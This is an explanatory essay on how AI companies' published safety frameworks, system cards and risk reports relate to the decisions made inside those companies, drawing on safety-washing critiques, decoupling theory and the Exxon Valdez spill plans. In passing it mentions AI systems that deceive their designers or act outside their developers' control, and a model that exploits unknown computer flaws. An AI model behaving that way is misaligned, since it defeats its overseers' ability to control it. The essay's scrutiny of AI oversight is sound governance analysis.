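# AI safety documents written for the public and the decisions made inside companies

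## Which safety documents AI companies publish and who reads them

AI companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish documents about the dangers of those models and how they plan to respond. Most concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks or acting outside its developers' control. The *published plan* is what a company tells outsiders about how it will assess and reduce the risks of its AI. The *operative plan* is the set of rules, priorities and expectations, written or unwritten, that people inside the company act on. Observers disagree about how closely the two match, and outsiders can normally read only the published plan.

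### The kinds of document

The most general kind of safety document is the *safety framework*, a standing policy that names the dangerous capabilities a company tests for. If tests show that a model has one of them, the company must put specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve frameworks. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

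AI companies must decide whether to build or release a model, and with what protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.

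A *system card* is the safety report a company publishes when it releases a model. It gives the model's test results and describes its safeguards. The card relates to the decision to release the model, but the company has already made that decision by the time the card appears, often on the basis of other documents. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads internal reports, including one on safeguards, judges how much risk remains and advises the leadership. OpenAI publishes findings with each major release, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Names for these reports vary between companies. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for the model Muse Spark alongside a revised framework.

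A system card comes out with a release, so a model that only the company's own staff use may never get one. Anthropic's *risk reports* are meant to cover that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk from all publicly deployed models, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic makes that judgement between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of the model.

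The report describes how the models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the protections in place and the overall level of risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, because it informs the decision on whether to continue developing and deploying the models. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway.

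A *roadmap* describes safety work that a company has not yet done. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, first published in February 2026, sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, policy and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". The roadmap bears on decisions about staff and money. The company hopes it will act as a *forcing function*, a public goal that pushes it to do work it would otherwise put off.

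The last type is the *compliance framework*, which a company publishes to meet a legal duty and which may be separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under Californian law and the public summary of a fuller framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets numerical thresholds for severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also commits OpenAI to record why it considers the remaining risk from a model acceptable, so in principle it can affect release decisions as well. OpenAI's voluntary framework stays in force and may define catastrophic risk differently. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the voluntary one as "the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the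 law. Anthropic similarly uses separate documents for legal requirements that its policy does not cover.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a government AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. Seven companies published their first in February 2025, according to the dates of every public version in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). By November 2025, the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled within the year, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Zhu's September 2026 collection still included twelve companies. Of the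 other eight companies that made the Seoul promise, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last captured in December 2025, lists six with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two, IBM and Samsung, with documents of another kind. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also had none when the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, and the European code requires its signatories to keep one and send it to the EU's AI Office.

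### The readers

The first readers work for the company. For staff, a framework is, at least on paper, an instruction about which tests to run and who must sign. The board can use it to check on management. Anthropic shares its roadmap with every full-time employee. At least 200 employees receive the full text of a risk report, all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version, and the public receives a separate version. The line between inside and outside is therefore blurred, because most employees also lack access to some of what their company knows.

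Regulators read the documents to see whether a company has met its duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists several other groups that could use a public assessment of these documents. Investors want to know their exposure to AI-related risks. Businesses that build a model into their products want to know which operational and legal risks they would take on, and campaigners look for what voluntary promises don't cover. Rival companies also read the documents. When one company commits to a measure, the others find it harder to argue that the measure is impractical. Anthropic has made some of its promises depend on what competitors do, which gives it its own reason to study their documents.

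Journalists tend to cover a framework when it changes. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra had neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Safety researchers read more systematically, and some assign scores or grades. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had seven experts grade nine companies. Public documents did not give the experts enough information, so the institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five returned.

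One text is unlikely to serve all these readers equally well. A tester needs to know which version of the model to test and by what date. An investor has little interest in those details, and a competitor might use them to its advantage.

### Four gaps between a published and an operative plan

Suppose a fictional company called Larkfield publishes the sentence "We test the final model before release."

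Larkfield's published sentence about testing its final model is true, but it leaves out that the testing lasts only two days and that, by then, the company's engineers have been using the model on its own software for three months. A reader could wrongly assume that Larkfield tests the model for weeks before anyone uses it, and nothing in the sentence would correct them.

Larkfield's framework has four pages on testing, but the launch date takes up most of the hour in weekly meetings, and managers' bonuses depend on it. Nobody has broken a rule or hidden a fact, yet an employee who had to choose between running a second round of tests and meeting the launch date would know that the date mattered more.

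Larkfield fails to keep a promise. It tests the model on 1 March, trains it for two more weeks to fix a fault in its writing, and releases the later version without repeating the tests. The testers ran out of time, though everyone involved would agree that they should have run the tests again.

Larkfield's internal launch manual counts a test of any version from the past 30 days as a test of the final model. The testers who skip the second round are following this manual rather than the company's published rules.

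A company can therefore release the same untested model by breaking a promise or by following a separate plan. The two cases differ in what the people involved believed the rule was, and this affects the remedy. Closer supervision might have caught the lapse in March, but under the manual it would only have made sure that staff followed the weaker rule. The two cases can be hard to separate, though. If the tests slip at every launch and no one objects, staff will come to expect it, and an expectation that people act on is part of the operative plan even if no one writes it down.

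Companies may also do more safety work than their public documents describe. Larkfield, for example, might test its models halfway through training and never mention it. OpenAI wrote its compliance framework to meet baseline legal requirements, and says that its internal practices sometimes go beyond them. In those cases, someone who read only that document would underestimate what the company does.

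### Legitimate redactions

Some omissions have good reasons. Anthropic gives four for *redaction*, the removal of passages from a document before publication, and says there may be others. Export controls, national-security restrictions or contracts with third parties may forbid disclosure. The passage may contain trade secrets, such as how the company trains its models. It may help someone cause harm, or it may expose an individual's private affairs. Larkfield, for example, has a public-safety reason not to publish the questions it uses to test for knowledge of weapons, because they would reveal which knowledge matters. The questions might also end up in the training data of its next model and spoil the test.

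Readers cannot check whether the stated reason for a redaction holds. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. For some reports, it also promises a review by an outside organisation with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer sees everything except what is withheld to comply with the law or protect legal rights, and comments publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. This review is compulsory when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The company's own officers, its board or the trust decide whether a report meets that description, although employees who hold the full text can object. In other cases, the trust can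 request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and the company must arrange one, though that review may be private.

### Why outsiders rarely see a gap

A dated test log, the launch manual, or an hour in the weekly meeting would settle the matter at Larkfield, but none of these is public. A difference of emphasis may not be recorded in any document. Those who grade companies often have to take the company's word. In an indicator on the Seoul promises, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that the extent of implementation "is not clear" for some signatories, and where it recorded substantial implementation, it relied on the companies' own survey answers.

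Vague wording adds to the difficulty. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. If Larkfield had written "We test models as appropriate", almost nothing it did could have contradicted that sentence.

Companies also revise these documents. Meta's framework has had three names in less than two years, and the latest, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, appears in the reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Zhu compared successive versions of companies' frameworks, promise by promise, and checked whether each company's own account of the revision told readers what had changed. In the eight traced revisions that came with an account, Zhu found 392 substantive changes. For 64% of them, the account did not tell readers that the specific promise had changed and in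 which direction. For 30%, it did not even mention the general area. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but readers can miss changes whatever the exact figures. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Anyone who checked Meta's conduct against the new file alone would have been using a narrower promise without knowing it.

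A few outsiders have recently been given more access to the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting assessors from METR and three other organisations on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for discussions with employees and for rules on what the assessors may publish and when.

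## The argument that published safety documents are written to reassure

Critics of safety documents think companies write them mainly to win trust. They argue that repeating tests, delaying a launch or keeping a dangerous model off the market costs a company money in wages and lost sales, whereas a paragraph about careful testing costs almost nothing. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has done the work it describes, so investors, customers and lawmakers reward the description about as much as they would the work. Larkfield's managers could believe every word of their framework and still hire another writer before another tester, because the writer brings a quicker return. The published plan can therefore come to differ from the one the company follows without anyone lying. If the critics are right, asking companies to publish more will mostly produce more publicity.

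### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

Environmentalists complained about this kind of behaviour, which they call greenwashing, long before any AI company had a safety framework. Greenwashing means misleading people into thinking that a company or product does less environmental harm than it does. In the late 2010s, after scandals over disinformation and misused personal data, critics adapted the word to "ethics-washing" for technology companies, which were publishing ethical principles and setting up ethics boards. Green (2021), introducing the collection *Technology Ethics in Action*, defined ethics-washing as "embracing the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist government regulation" without any commitment to behave ethically.

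The best-known treatment of this idea is *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), in which the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued that companies were using the word "ethics" to support self-regulation and hands-off government. A longer version in *Technology Ethics in Action* adds examples. Companies hired moral philosophers but gave them little power over policy. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on responsible AI, then withdrew it about a week later, after more than 2,500 employees had petitioned against one of its members. Bietti thought it more important to ask whether such a board's decisions could constrain what Google does for profit than whether its members have varied backgrounds, as critics often do.

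Bietti also named the opposite fault, "ethics bashing", which means dismissing moral reasoning as a cover story because companies have sometimes used it that way. Bietti thought most corporate ethics programmes were morally wrong, but still objected to critics who dismissed ethics as a poor substitute for law. Readers of safety documents can make the same mistake if they see one empty policy and dismiss the next without checking what it commits the company to. By March 2026 the older term, "ethics washing", was common enough that Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, could assume most people knew it. Harcourt, a philosopher at Oxford, added that a serious ethical response to AI must do more than challenge superficial labels.

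*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, brought the word "safetywashing" into wider use, although a commenter there remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Scholl modeled the idea on greenwashing, using the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Chevron spends little on looking after the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl's AI example was a new company that called its plan to train models to operate other software the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl allowed that greenwashing often does some good and that some people take part in it in good faith, such as hotel managers who sincerely care about water when they ask guests to reuse towels.

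*Beware safety-washing*, an essay from January 2023, defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when that is false. For example, a company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it best, or show off a safety team to journalists while giving the team little power. According to the essay, safety-washing leads people to work for or fund companies they would have avoided had they known more. It also leads the public to believe that someone has the problem under control, and it gives a company less reason to work on safety because the company already gets credit for being safe.

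In the comments on the essay, one reader pointed out a problem with the comparison to greenwashing. Anyone can measure a factory's carbon emissions, but researchers disagree about what makes AI safe, so the accusation could become a "bludgeon" against whoever favours a different approach. A company that works on biased or hateful outputs may sincerely consider that safety work. The essay's author conceded the danger and replied that there is less agreement about food and climate than people think. The author also distinguished developers who work on bias because they think it matters from those who do so because the public is worried about safety in general and bias is the easier problem. Only the second group would mislead anyone, though both could describe their work in the same words.

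The word gained another meaning in 2024, when *Safetywashing*, a research paper that shares its title with Scholl's post, applied it to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The paper compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with measures of their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, models that were more capable overall, or that had used more computing power in training, also scored as safer. A company could therefore build a larger model, do no extra safety work, and truthfully report a better safety score. In a system card, such a result would be misleading because of the test's label, which the company may have adopted from outside researchers without questioning it.

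### Three charges against five frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines whole safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It argues that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, that the mechanisms they describe leave dangerous gaps, and that they write in ways that hide the hard problems. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper, are writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that highly capable AI could end in human extinction. The paper gives their own views, not the institute's.

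The case for the first charge rests mostly on omissions. None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards or described a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. NASA, by contrast, often publishes both its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. The companies' commitments to stop were also weak. Anthropic promised to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling", including by managing its finances so that it could afford one, but later removed the passage. Google DeepMind wrote that its response to a model it could not make safe "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". OpenAI promised to restrict work on models at its highest risk level but made an exception for "safety-enhancing development", which could cover much ordinary training.

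The second charge concerns testing. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have known how to draw the ability out. The three writers found that the companies planned for false alarms but hardly at all for misses. OpenAI, for instance, would repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled, which assumes that no dangerous ability will appear after a smaller increase. Meta considered a threat only if its staff could trace a causal path from the model to the catastrophe, so its assessment missed any threat that nobody had thought of. Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it left out carried substantial risk, but the same policy left out highly persuasive AI as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

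For the third charge, Collman and colleagues edited the companies' sentences to add the doubt they thought an honest author would have expressed. They added "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its baseline safeguards are "appropriate for all of our current models", and put "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm". Each addition changes a statement about a model into a statement about the company's opinion of it, which could be wrong. Their example from xAI is a statement that its safeguards are adequate "only if" its model Grok scores within certain limits on the company's tests. A model could meet that condition and still have inadequate safeguards, because "only if" makes the scores necessary but not sufficient.

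Some of this evidence is out of date, since the OpenAI text dated from December 2023 and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all replaced the versions under review. Anthropic's risk reports now supply part of the overall assessment that the three writers wanted. Their demand for numbers is also open to dispute, because a company that wants to reassure can publish a low probability as easily as a vague sentence, and a precise figure may reassure more. Collman and colleagues expected critics to attack any numbers the companies gave, and considered that an advantage. Outsiders can argue with an estimate of 2%, and a company that has published one must explain itself if it later acts as though the figure were 20%.

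The writers also argued that the companies are under pressure to avoid making a well-calibrated assessment, because it would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether such companies should exist at all. They admitted that they could "only guess" at the mixture of "honest mistakes, habitual practices, motivated reasoning, cynical craft, or other causes" through which that pressure produced the particular gaps.

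### Studies of the wording

Critics have found promotional language in the frameworks themselves. When Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in 2024, one reader in an online discussion labelled the purpose of each passage in the introduction. The policy opened with AI's "transformative benefits for our society and economy", which the reader marked as positive framing. Two passages promoted Anthropic as a leader, one by calling its 2023 policy "first-of-its-kind". The reader thought three others were meant to discourage lawmakers from regulating too much or too soon. The reader also thought Anthropic had written the introduction to look good to regulators, and wondered which parts of the company had worked on it. The first version contained some of the same material, less prominently.

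An introduction isn't binding, so a company can fill it with publicity and still write strict rules after it. Another reader objected to the wording of the rules themselves. In the same 2024 version, Anthropic used the phrase "unable to make the required showing" for a model that this reader more bluntly said "might be terribly dangerous".

Academic researchers have looked at larger samples. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company, 75 documents in all. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem natural. Two of the researchers developed a set of codes on small batches of documents, and one then applied the codes to all 75.

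The researchers found that the companies spread responsibility over themselves, users, governments and civil society, while leaving it unclear who would be held responsible for harm that had already happened. The companies welcomed regulation, but with conditions. Anthropic wanted rules "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing the law on who pays for damage done by AI. The companies also often drew comparisons with nuclear power and aviation and claimed technical expertise. The researchers concluded that such language presents the companies as the indispensable guardians of AI safety.

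Blog-style updates and opinion pieces made up 66 of the 75 documents, so the findings apply more to how the companies talk about safety in general than to frameworks or system cards. De and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain whom the companies were writing for. They also had no comparison group. A university or government agency might spread responsibility just as widely when it writes about safety, so the habit may not be specific to companies.

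For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber contained the word. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Ethics was mentioned in a larger share of research publications by OpenAI or its staff and partners (31 of 180, or about 17%). The researchers concluded that OpenAI had absorbed ethics into a narrower vocabulary of safety and compliance, and they called the result significant ethics-washing.

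The counts are solid, but they may not be enough to support the conclusion. They are raw totals, so part of the growth may come from OpenAI publishing more articles. Words also change their meaning. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a trained program uses to choose its next action, not in the sense of government policy. More seriously, how often a company uses the word "ethics" doesn't show how well it treats people. Wilfley and colleagues themselves asked for further research into whether the statements match technical practice.

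*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. It sorts the clauses that apply to the company's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee by strength. The weakest clauses only *allow* an action, stronger ones *encourage* or *request* it, and the strongest *demand* it, with no way to opt out. The paper also compares the dangers that OpenAI gives priority for testing with a list of 24 categories of AI risk drawn from the research literature.

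Coggins and colleagues mainly find that OpenAI's framework requires nothing. OpenAI requests tests for three areas of risk, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the advisory group and decides what resources the work gets. OpenAI also stated, "for the avoidance of doubt", that the leadership may decide without the group's participation. The company had dropped the framework's earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they were not used in its day-to-day work. Coggins and colleagues read this as encouragement to release "medium" models without extra safeguards, as OpenAI had already done with o1. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise,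 and stays more protective than the rival.

Some of these findings are stronger than others. The framework gives no priority to 21 of the 24 categories, but OpenAI did not write it to cover several of those, such as environmental harm and unequal employment, and the company tests for some others, including bias and hallucination, under different procedures. The finding that the framework demands nothing follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues observed that the framework is physically only a PDF file, and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. The chief executive's power to override the advisory group is more serious because it would be a weakness under any method of analysis.

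OpenAI's public statement that its leadership can go ahead without its safety advisers also counts against the theory that it wrote the document to reassure. A company that only wanted to reassure readers would have left that statement out. A defender of the theory can answer that few people read that far, and that most know the framework from headlines and summaries. That may be true, but the fault would then lie in the publicity around the document rather than in the document itself.

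### The charge that companies write to alarm

Other critics think that AI companies frighten people on purpose. De and colleagues found many warnings in their sample, including warnings about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and about systems that deceive their designers. OpenAI's announcement that a model had reached its Critical level for hacking is a warning to governments, but it may also work as an advertisement to customers who want a powerful model and investors who want to own part of one.

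Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, argued that technology companies replace problems of structural injustice that would be expensive for them to solve with science fiction, and replace law with self-regulation. De and colleagues cite several scholars who make the milder claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from misinformation, inequality and environmental damage today. Wilfley and colleagues, drawing partly on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, wrote that the company's executives emphasized catastrophic risk and turned attention away from nearer concerns such as lost jobs.

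Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have similar suspicions. According to a comment under the online essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts the accuracy of some of Anthropic's safety research, thinks the company's managers play clever publicity games, and urges people to keep looking hard for early signs of danger. This account is second-hand, and it does not accuse Anthropic of using the policy itself as a publicity game.

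The companies describe their warnings as candour. Anthropic wrote in its March 2025 policy that "clearly communicating about the nature and extent of those risks" has been important since its founding. It has also argued that regulations should be few and simple, because badly designed ones would discredit the cause of preventing catastrophes. A company that published warnings for commercial reasons could make the same statements of purpose.

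Whether alarm works as marketing depends on how much it harms the company, and the critics disagree about this. Collman and colleagues think that frank talk about danger would drive investors away and bring regulators in. If so, a company that publishes alarming results is acting against its own interests, which is a reason to believe it. Tafani's argument requires the opposite, that warnings about distant catastrophe do companies little harm and keep lawmakers away from expensive problems. Each may be right about different statements. A general remark about future superintelligence commits a company to nothing, but the Critical rating committed OpenAI to extra safeguards, so that warning placed a burden on the company even if it also helped sales.

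The two charges are also compatible. A company can alarm people about the technology while reassuring them about itself, and the guardianship that De and colleagues describe requires both, since people need a guardian only if the technology is dangerous. But a critic who accepts both charges risks learning nothing from the text. If the critic takes a calm document as evidence that the company wants to soothe people and an alarming one as evidence that it wants to sell its product, no document could count in the company's favour.

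### From wording to a second plan

A safety document's wording is good evidence of its intended audience. A passage that advises against early regulation, for example, is unlikely to be meant for the engineers who run the tests. But the wording is much weaker evidence that those engineers follow a different plan, because honest companies also want to impress regulators. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of companies with a weaker private plan would open their framework with promotional language, and that 80% of companies without one would do the same. After seeing such an opening, a reader should raise the probability of a weaker private plan only from 50% to about 53%.

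Vague commitments are somewhat more informative. A company that fully intended to stop at a certain point would have less need to write that it "may" stop. It would still have some need, because its lawyers would want room for unforeseen cases, and a firm promise could put the company in breach over a technicality.

A sentence as vague as "We test models as appropriate" fits several arrangements inside a company. Larkfield's testers might work from a strict manual that the company keeps private for security reasons, or from a lax one that it would be embarrassed to publish. They might also have no manual, only that sentence and their own judgement. Collman and colleagues lean towards something like the last case. They suggested that the gaps in the public strategies reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans, which would mean that the published plans match the ones in use and that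 both are poor. A critic who suspects a hidden plan could accept all their findings about the texts and still disagree about what the companies do internally.

Some of the criticism holds whatever happens inside a company, because it concerns only what the company has promised. If the chief executive is allowed to overrule the safety advisers, outsiders cannot rely on the advisers having the last word, even if the chief executive has never overruled them. An accusation of safety-washing needs more evidence. *Beware safety-washing* defines the term as giving a false impression that a company puts safety high among its priorities. Studies of wording can show that a company gives this impression, but showing that it is false requires looking at what the company does. Scholl did this for Chevron's butterfly preserve by comparing what the company spent on the advertisements with what it spent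 on the butterflies.

An AI company's budgets, its launch records or the testimony of people who worked there could show a gap between its published safety documents and its decisions. Even then, the gap might not show that the company wrote the documents to reassure anyone. Sociologists call the separation of an organisation's formal policy from its daily practice *decoupling*, and their explanation for it does not require that anybody meant to deceive.

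## How plans written for outsiders come apart from practice

In the 1970s, most theories of organisation held that a company's official structure (its departments, job titles, policies and stated goals) existed to coordinate the work. But researchers who studied workplaces kept finding that staff broke the rules and that managers never carried out many of their decisions. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt these structures partly because outsiders expect them. They used this to explain how honest people can end up with a policy that has little effect on what they do.

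### How decoupling happens

Laws, courts, professional bodies and public opinion shape the common idea of a responsible organisation. A company sets up a safety department because it would look negligent without one. No Smoking signs help protect it from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. It may pay economists for forecasts that no one reads or believes, because if its plans fail, the managers can show investors that they followed a prudent procedure. Meyer and Rowan called such ideas about responsible organisations "myths" because people accept them without checking whether they improve the work, though some may well improve it.

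The structure then gets in the way of the work. Outsiders write general rules that may not fit particular cases, as when a curriculum required by the government doesn't suit the children in the room. Different outsiders also want different things, so an organisation that tries to please them all takes on conflicting rules. It could refuse the rules and lose support, or admit that they don't fit the work, which would discredit the rules. It could also promise reform, but that would imply that its present arrangements are inadequate. Anthropic's roadmap has some of this effect, since it lists what the company has yet to do.

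Organisations that depend on outside approval tend to keep their rules but avoid checking whether the work follows them. Managers delegate the work to professionals without supervising it closely. They set goals so vague that no one can fail to meet them, or they measure the wrong thing. A school, for example, may report how many students graduated but say little about what they learned. Inspections become formalities because thorough ones would record where the work departs from the rules. Staff solve problems among themselves, sometimes by breaking the rules, and come to value colleagues who do this well.

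All this relies on people assuming in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, since checking would suggest doubt. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments share it, since accepting an organisation's credentials is easier than inspecting its work.

Larkfield's launch manual counts any test from the past 30 days as a test of the final model. A team leader could have written that rule to get through a month in which engineers changed the model every day. In this scenario, the lawyer who drafted the public framework assumed that the testers followed it, the testers assumed that the lawyer had allowed for ordinary practice, and nobody compared the two documents.

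Meyer and Rowan offered a theory and suggested ways to test it, but did not measure how common decoupling is. They also declined to say whether decoupled organisations perform worse overall. People who believe in the official goals may work hard to meet them by other means, and some theorists think that public aspirations can eventually change practice. A gap between policy and practice therefore does not by itself show that the practice is dangerous.

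### Fantasy documents and the Exxon Valdez

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, studied organisations that had to plan for things nobody knew how to do. *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up enormous oil spills. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". They had no chance of working, but they reassured the organisations and the public that someone was in control. According to Clarke's website, people present these fantasies as real promises that they can keep. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) described such organisations as "presumptuous and overconfident", which suggests that the planners may have been reassuring themselves as well.

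Clarke's examples include the plans for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan oil pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez, had a plan because state law required one, and the state had approved it. Alyeska had worked through a hypothetical spill of 8.4 million gallons in the sound and estimated that crews would recover about half of the oil at sea. It aimed to begin responding within five hours. Alyeska also listed 136 sensitive areas and calculated how much floating barrier would protect them, but it gave no clear guidance on how many people and how much equipment would be needed to lay the barriers, or how long that would take. Skinner and Reilly (1989), in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, the official report to the president, found that nobody had known before the accident how much equipment was in storage.

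The tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef just after midnight on 24 March 1989 and lost about 10.1 million gallons of oil within five hours. The barge that should have brought containment equipment was empty because Alyeska had unloaded it for repairs. While workers were reloading it, Alyeska diverted the cranes to load a tug. The barge left ten hours after the spill and arrived two hours later.

Alyeska also planned to use dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, but acknowledged in its plan that this would be difficult because the equipment had to come from Arizona. On the morning of the spill, Alyeska asked for permission to spread 50,000 gallons that afternoon. It had less than 4,000 gallons at the terminal and no aircraft or equipment to spread it. Another 16,800 gallons were elsewhere in Alaska. At about six in the evening, a helicopter crew tested some from a bucket, and the Coast Guard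 officer in charge decided that the sea was too calm for it to work. Exxon took over the next day. Its plan, which no law required, contained nothing specific to the sound, and the only equipment it mentioned was a van and some sampling gear.

Alyeska could have avoided some of these failures by spending more to keep the barge loaded and buy more dispersant. But Skinner and Reilly concluded that the spill was beyond the physical capability of the barriers and skimmers then in use in the United States, so crews could not have recovered the estimated half of the oil even if a full barge had arrived on time. They wrote that the plans had "an unreal quality" and had arguably made people more complacent. According to *A Report to the President*, the companies and both governments had also grown complacent because more than 8,700 oil shipments had passed through the sound without serious incident.

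Speaking for Alyeska, Polasek (1989) told a state inquiry that the federal Department of the Interior had also approved the company's spill plan. The state had recommended changes after earlier exercises, and one critique of those exercises had warned that Alyeska's coordinator needed to be at the site of a spill. On the day of the spill, the coordinator did not go out with the Coast Guard. Approval had shown only that Alyeska had a plan, and although the exercises revealed a weakness, Alyeska had not fixed it.

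The state inquiry, by the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), explained the disaster differently from how Clarke later did. The commission thought that people had known how to prevent it but had stopped taking the precautions. When tankers first used Valdez in 1977, the state, the industry and the Coast Guard agreed that ships would slow down for ice and stay in their lanes. The commission found that this system worked for two years, until legal action by the oil industry stopped the state from enforcing the rules. Shippers then ignored them to save time, and the Exxon Valdez was outside the lanes, avoiding ice, when it ran aground. The commission's chairman had led the task force behind the original precautions, so he had some reason to think well of them, but the argument is strong because the quality of the clean-up plan would not have mattered if the ship had kept to its lane.

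Another reply to Clarke is that better plans turned out to be possible. Two weeks after the spill, Alaska's governor issued an emergency order giving Alyeska 38 days to set up a system that could handle another spill of the same size. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response* describes the system that grew out of the order as robust. On that view, the task had always been possible, and Alyeska's earlier plan was a cheap one. But the same account quotes a former BP lawyer who recalled that the local fishing fleet wanted ten times as much equipment while the industry wanted half as much. The order made Alyeska buy equipment it could have bought years earlier, but nobody could say with much confidence how much was enough.

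### The Nimrod safety case

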